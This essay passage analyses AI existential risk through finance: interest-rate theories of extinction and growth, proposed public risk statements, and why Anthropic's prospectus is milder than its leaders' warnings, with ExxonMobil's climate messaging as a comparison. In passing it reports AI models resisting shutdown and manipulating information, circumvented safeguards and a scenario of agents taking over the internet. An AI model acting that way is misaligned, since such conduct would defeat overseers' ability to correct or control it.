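Even if the chance of extinction cancels out when investors choose between shares and bonds, it might still affect how much they save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or expect AI to make them rich. If enough people expect either outcome, borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend.

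The standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of their spending, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. Suppose impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and *γ* is 1. Then the rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate goes to 11%. If they expect no extra growth but a 1% chance of extinction each year, it goes to 4%.

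In an earlier post making the same argument, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either AI powerful enough to transform the economy was unlikely to arrive in that time, or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the first view and added other signs to look for. Shares in the companies that owned AI would be expensive if investors expected it to go well. If they expected it to go badly, most assets would be cheap, but enjoyable things would be expensive because people would rush to spend their money.

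That evidence is now more than three years old, and one of the signs has changed. SpaceX and Anthropic listed at a combined value of more than $3 trillion, so investors clearly expect a great deal from the owners of AI. By the logic of that list, the valuations suggest that investors expect a good outcome, but they also fit an ordinary boom in a profitable technology.

The argument works better for growth than for extinction. Growth varies between countries and decades, so economists can check whether interest rates follow it, and Chow and colleagues found that they do. Nobody can check the response to extinction risk this way. Hubinger's figure of just over 10% in ten years comes to about 1% a year, so it should add about one percentage point to the real rate. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about three points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because the Federal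 Reserve was fighting inflation, so an extra point from fear of AI would be hard to detect.

Traders also have little reason to correct the market if it is wrong. If a share is too cheap, people who notice can buy it and wait for the price to rise. But an investor who thinks the market is ignoring extinction makes money only if others become frightened before it happens. It's also doubtful that people save less when they are moderately afraid of the end of the world, since someone who puts the chance at 10% still expects a 90% chance of needing a pension.

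Other critics have attacked the part about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". People can get richer by consuming more of the same goods, which makes each extra dollar matter less. They can also get richer because new goods become available. If AI is about to invent a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to a life, it makes sense to save for it, and interest rates could fall.

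Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In his model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for owning shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. If he is right, low bond yields are compatible with almost any belief about AI.

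Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, avoided some of these problems by looking at how yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US yields tended to fall. In a simple model like Chow and colleagues', this would mean that the releases made investors expect less growth or worry less about extreme outcomes, including extinction. In a model like Maresca's, it could mean that investors had started to take the technology more seriously. Because the same fall in yields fits both interpretations, bond prices can't show whether investors took Anthropic's warning seriously.

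### Should there be a second document for the public?

Even a warning that passed all four tests would have informed only investors. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to also count the costs to everyone else. He traces the prospectus to the railway manias, when investors needed to be told what might go wrong for them, and thinks AI calls for a similar correction for outsiders.

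His remedy is a "Public Risk Statement" that Anthropic would file alongside its prospectus. He would draw its subjects from a register of 103 AI risks he built with the charity Oxfam. The register records who bore the consequences of each risk and whether a remedy exists. He says that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in passing and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practicing. In the statement, the company would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

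The proposal has a good basis in existing law. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that its publications so far describe its efforts and not their results. A requirement to report results would modestly extend a duty the company chose to accept.

A further statement would only partly duplicate existing documents. Anthropic already has its safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring every developer to publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months. A further statement about biological weapons or loss of control would mostly repeat these. But they are about catastrophes, and readers wouldn't look in them to find out what happened to a doctor's skills.

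A harder problem is deciding which company is responsible for disclosing a harm. Chakravorti's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who relied too much on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labeled disturbing text. The Dutch government's system wasn't Anthropic's, and the Kenyan labeling was for OpenAI. Anthropic could have published a complete and honest statement about its own products without mentioning either. An industry-wide register may be a better tool for harms like these than a document from each company.

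He also argues that harms to outsiders eventually reach shareholders through lawsuits or lost customers. If a particular harm does, and the loss is large enough, Item 105 already requires the company to disclose it. The case for a separate document is strongest for harms that never reach shareholders, and an appeal to shareholders' interests doesn't work for those.

The penalty for a false statement would also affect what companies write. With no penalty, the statement would probably turn into marketing. With liability like that of a prospectus, lawyers would write it, and they would probably make it long and general because judges prefer such warnings. Anthropic already expects plaintiffs to quote its public statements, so it would have strong reason to be careful. A dated list of incidents, with the number of people harmed and what the company changed afterwards, would best avoid both problems,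 because it is hard to fill with boilerplate and fairly easy to check. But it would be of little use for an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would cover only harms that have already happened.

A new statement would need to fill a gap in Delaware's existing duty. The law requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years, but doesn't by itself require it to publish the report. Only stockholders can sue if the company neglects the people its conduct affects, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A worker harmed by Anthropic's products would have to buy about 20,600 shares, at the first day's closing price, before she could sue on those grounds.

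## Why would a company's filings and its leaders' warnings differ?

If a company's lawyers cut the chief executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from a prospectus out of habit, a careful investor can look it up and carry on. If he exaggerates the risk on podcasts to sell software, she should trust the prospectus over the podcasts. If he is sincere and the company toned down his warnings before selling shares, she should trust the podcasts instead.

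Five explanations have serious advocates. Filings and speeches may have different purposes. Lawyers may remove whatever a plaintiff could use. The public warnings may be marketing or a bid for favorable rules. Leaders may believe their warnings while commercial pressure softens the filings. Or a company's leaders may disagree, leaving it no single view to publish. The table shows how a filing would compare with the leader's public statements under each explanation.

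| Explanation | Harm | Cause | Likelihood and timing | Safeguards | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different purposes | The same events, if they would cost the company money | Anything that could cause a loss | Absent, because the form doesn't ask | As frank as the leader | Shareholders in filings, the public in safety reports |
| Legal caution | A long list in general terms | Every possible cause | Absent, unless the company can back up a figure | Franker than the leader | Mostly shareholders |
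| Marketing | Milder than in speech | Ordinary failures, not an all-powerful product | Absent, because nobody will sign for the figure | More reassuring than the leader | Humanity in speech only |
| Commercial pressure | Milder than in speech | Rivals and criminals more than its own models | Absent, or lower | More reassuring than the leader | Mostly the company |
| Disagreement | A worry that some people have | Causes that everyone accepts | Absent, or a wide range | Mixed messages | Depends on who signs |

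The missing percentage is the most obvious difference between Dario Amodei's remarks and Anthropic's prospectus, but all five explanations predict it, so it barely helps in choosing among them. The columns on harm, safeguards and victims are more helpful.

### Different readers

The first explanation is that securities law requires a company to warn the people buying its shares. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) gives this explanation and adds that "Nobody asked the rest of us."

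The wording of Anthropic's prospectus fits this explanation. It warned that the company's models might develop faster than its safety measures, and listed the results as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", in a passage that Ortutay quotes. In September, Amodei had described a similar worry as a swarm of agents taking over the internet. The best evidence is that developers' securities filings mostly describe harm to the company, while their safety reports describe harm to the public. The same company can publish both in the same year, so its beliefs can't explain why the two documents focus on different victims.

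But a filing's purpose doesn't fully determine what goes into it. Anthropic and SpaceX filled in the same form under the same rule, and apparently only Anthropic mentioned extinction. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power enough to "destabilize the geopolitical order", which doesn't seem to be mainly about the share price. Purpose also can't explain why developers' risk reports contain no overall probability of catastrophe, since those reports are meant to assess the danger to the public.

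### Lawyers

The main evidence for legal caution comes from court rulings that Cazier, McMullin and Treu studied, in which judges favored long, general warnings. A lawyer who knows those rulings will also disclose bad news freely, because the company is legally safer admitting a problem than offering reassurance.

By Mills's count, Anthropic's prospectus has the longest risk section of the technology listings she compared. The Straits Times reports that the September draft mentioned models that resist shutdown and manipulate information, so the lawyers do not seem to have been trying to keep buyers calm.

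Legal caution would also explain why Anthropic published its "may imminently" warning about AI-accelerated research but not Amodei's 25% figure. The warning rested on internal estimates, whereas a lawyer would struggle to defend the 25% figure in court.

However, lawyers' deletions probably don't explain why OpenAI's, Alphabet's and Meta's documents give no probability of catastrophe, because Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg seem never to have given one. SpaceX also fits this explanation poorly. Its lawyers had good reason to include Elon Musk's most frequent warning, but they left it out of 38 pages of warnings.

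### "Doom marketing"

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) named Nvidia's Jensen Huang as one of these critics. Huang had called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous".

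Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes the best version of the argument that warnings of catastrophe are advertising, because he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he argues that a warning can be sincere and still be advertising, "intentional or not". AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, and he thinks investors will supply it only for an enormously powerful technology. As he puts it, if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails". The left-wing magazine Jacobin had made much the same argument in September, in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which argues that insiders who predict extinction are claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

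Anthropic has used the danger of AI in an advertisement. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a July commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. But such an ad seems to sell Anthropic's trustworthiness more than its models' power, and a company can only sell itself as the responsible one if people already think the product is dangerous. Serazio's own research suggests that doom is not the usual pitch. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which companies also use to sell most office software.

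The political version of the argument is that leaders talk about extinction to avoid rules on present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and seconds later praised voluntary rules that companies had designed. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

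This shows that the extinction warning was useful to the industry, but not that leaders gave it for that reason. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that anyone planned it in a secret meeting. The companies' lobbying also fits the theory poorly, because firms that want to shut out competitors usually ask for licensing requirements, and Anthropic's draft bill had none. The industry figures who have played down the danger, such as Huang and Marc Andreessen, have acted more like the cigarette makers.

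Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now campaign on the subject, and Hinton left Google to do so.

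He also shows that the warnings began before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. In a 62-page record from October 2013, Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time, debates strategy on superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the danger. Several people have risked or given up money to give their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

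I find this convincing on whether Amodei believes what he says, but less convincing as an answer to Serazio. Someone who believed in 2013 that AI would be powerful enough to end the world had a good reason to start an AI company, and the same belief now helps him raise money. Sincerity also doesn't explain how often or when he repeats a warning.

Warning of extinction also has drawbacks for a company. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, sent Amodei a letter that cited Coxon, Evan Hubinger and the 25% figure. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might kill them. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and was weeks away from its listing, so it had little to gain from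 the letter.

### Leaders who mean it

Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* that AI companies are more afraid than ever and that the way their founders set them up makes it impossible for any of them to stop. If he is right, we would expect companies to express the most alarm in private, somewhat less in public, and the least in documents that affect their finances.

There is some evidence of this. Coxon wrote that executives admit in private to fears they tone down for the press. Herbst relays an October report by Axios that senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe, "most likely a cyberattack", which could cut off banking, the internet or even water. According to the report, they expect such an event. Anthropic's prospectus only warns of one as a possibility. OpenAI replied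 that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. (The executives also hoped to shape the laws that would follow, so people who suspect a bid for favorable rules can cite the same report.)

Some formal documents did get softer as the stakes rose. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, less than four months before it sent the SEC its first draft prospectus. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) criticizes Amodei's own September essay, although he acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

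The prospectus is the main evidence against this explanation. A company under pressure to reassure buyers would start by presenting its safeguards favorably, but Anthropic described its own as incomplete and already circumvented. It raised its rating of misalignment risk in August, as the listing approached, and added a warning about AI research sixteen days before it priced the shares. Commercial pressure may have affected Anthropic's promises more than its disclosures.

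### No single view

Alphabet is the best example of a company whose leaders disagree. Sundar Pichai and Hassabis differ even in speeches and interviews, so the purpose and legal liability of filings can't explain their disagreement. Alphabet's annual report is closer to Pichai's view, while Google DeepMind's safety policy is closer to Hassabis's.

OpenAI had a similar split early on. Alexander, drawing on The New Yorker, recounts that in 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy adviser. Hedley proposed that OpenAI avert an arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. He recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" This account relies on Hedley's memory of a dispute, and Brockman has since co-signed a proposal to limit superintelligence. But OpenAI's leaders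 still hold a wide range of opinions. Paul Christiano, now a director, once put the chance of doom at 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level, and Altman gives no figure.

Anthropic's phrase "concerns have been raised" is also what one would expect if its leaders couldn't agree to write "we believe". But a company whose leaders disagree can still publish numbers. If one executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another at 25%, the company can publish the range, and investors would learn a lot from the spread. Disagreement also can't explain SpaceX's filing, which omits the best-known fear of the man who dominates the company.

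### ExxonMobil, the other way around

The best-studied case of a company with conflicting messages runs in the opposite direction. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged ExxonMobil. These were 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from The New York Times. They recorded whether each document accepted or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, serious, and solvable.

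Among documents that took a position on whether humans are causing climate change, 83% of the peer-reviewed articles and 80% of the internal papers acknowledged that they are. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. Twenty-four documents, none of them advertorials, discussed the risk of "stranded assets", meaning oil and gas that the company might never be able to sell. The researchers concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

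Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president for research and development, gave its formal answer in a 2020 comment in the same journal, which Inside Climate News summarizes in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He objected that the researchers had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal papers, although the two were separate companies until 1999. He also said they had read only a small share of the advertorials, from a collection compiled by Greenpeace, and he cited a critical review of their method.

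The objection about Mobil was reasonable. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment*, answered it with a 1983 Mobil report, which warned that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the world by 3 to 6°F and raise the seas by 15 to 20 feet. They also noted that ExxonMobil had paid for the critical review to use in its defense against lawsuits. That is relevant, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was wrong. Their own study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, and ExxonMobil has treated such funding as part of a conspiracy against it.

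For an addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched much more widely and collected 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged it. The gap is a little smaller than in the original study but still very large. It includes advertorials from after the merger, such as one from 2000 in which the merged company wrote that climate models were "not yet capable of predicting Earth's global climate". The researchers judged the positions themselves and almost certainly knew which documents were advertisements, though many of the quotations leave little room for interpretation.

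ExxonMobil's later advertorials show how the word "risk" can make an established fact sound uncertain. From 2005, 15 advertorials acknowledged climate change, 14 of them only by implication, and 13 of the 15 used the word "risk" or "risks". *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021), which used software to analyze 180 documents, also found that the company relied on the word in public. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Supran quoted an ExxonMobil manager who described an effort to "carefully reset" the company's position on climate so that it would be "less exposed". Anthropic's sentence also depends on "risks", but the word is more accurate there because nobody knows whether AI will kill people on that scale, whereas by 2005 scientists had established that people were warming the planet.

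ExxonMobil had a straightforward motive for denial, because nobody buys gasoline for its effect on the climate. Customers do pay for AI because it is powerful, so an AI company might gain from publicity about the danger in a way that an oil company can't. This supports the marketing explanation, but it doesn't explain why Huang and Satya Nadella, who also sell powerful AI or the chips for it, have mostly been reassuring.

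The oil case also shows that investor law may do little about inconsistency. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018, claiming that the company had told investors to expect one cost from future climate rules while using a lower one in its own planning. In 2019 a judge ruled for ExxonMobil because the state hadn't proved that any reasonable investor was misled. The state lost even though it alleged a conflict between two sets of figures, which is more concrete than anything in the AI filings.

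### Companies usually sound better in public

Accounting researchers have found milder versions of the same pattern at ordinary companies. *Managers' Use of Language Across Alternative Disclosure Outlets* (Davis and Tama-Sweet, 2012) compared companies' earnings press releases with management's discussion of the same results in SEC filings, and found that managers were more pessimistic in the filings. Companies whose managers left more of their pessimism to the filing tended to have lower profits afterwards, so the filings contained real information that managers had played down in the press releases.

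Companies also appear to give specialist readers worse news in environmental reporting. *Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Depoers, Jeanjean and Jérôme, 2016) looked at large French companies that published emissions figures in their own annual or sustainability reports and also sent them to the Carbon Disclosure Project, an investor-backed survey. On average, the figures in the companies' own reports were lower, though some of the difference may come from counting different factories or subsidiaries.

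Companies usually disclose more risk in filings than in public statements, and legal liability is a good explanation for this. AI companies follow the pattern when they discuss business. Reuters, for instance, found SpaceX's prospectus more cautious than Musk's promises. When they discuss catastrophe, however, their leaders' public warnings are more severe than their filings. Liability should have made the filings at least as gloomy as the speeches. Anthropic's filing is that gloomy about safeguards and past accidents but not about extinction, so something besides liability has to explain the difference on extinction.

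### Which explanations the AI evidence can separate

Different purposes, legal caution and commercial pressure would each predict a prospectus that presents the company as the main victim and gives no probability of catastrophe, so those features don't help distinguish between the three explanations. Anthropic's candor about safeguards is a little evidence for legal caution over commercial pressure. For example, if legal caution would produce such candor 80% of the time and commercial pressure 20% of the time, someone who had thought the two equally likely should now favor legal caution by four to one. These numbers are invented, and all three explanations can be partly true.

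The contrast between Anthropic and SpaceX is more informative. Both companies listed in 2026, and both chief executives had given a probability of disaster. Their prospectuses served the same purpose under the same law, so neither factor can fully explain why only Anthropic's warned of extinction. Safety is part of what Anthropic sells, which fits the marketing explanation. But Hubinger and other employees had also posted their fears online weeks before the draft that Reuters saw. A plaintiff could have quoted those posts if the prospectus had left out the risk, so an omission was legally riskier for Anthropic than for SpaceX.

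Marketing and commercial pressure are the hardest explanations to tell apart because both predict loud warnings and milder filings. If the warnings are marketing, leaders should be calmer in private than in public, whereas if commercial pressure is softening the filings, they should be at least as frightened. Coxon's account, Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff worry more, the Axios report and Amodei's 2013 debate all suggest that they are more frightened in private. Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Amodei announced less than two weeks after the shares began trading, is further evidence that the warnings aren't only marketing, although a delay is also good publicity.

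All of this comes from a few people who chose to speak. Supran and Oreskes could compare ExxonMobil's public and private views because journalists had obtained internal papers and the company then published some of them. Nobody has a similar collection from an AI developer. The FTC's demand to Anthropic covers the safety of its products, so the agency may soon hold some relevant papers, but it normally keeps such material confidential.
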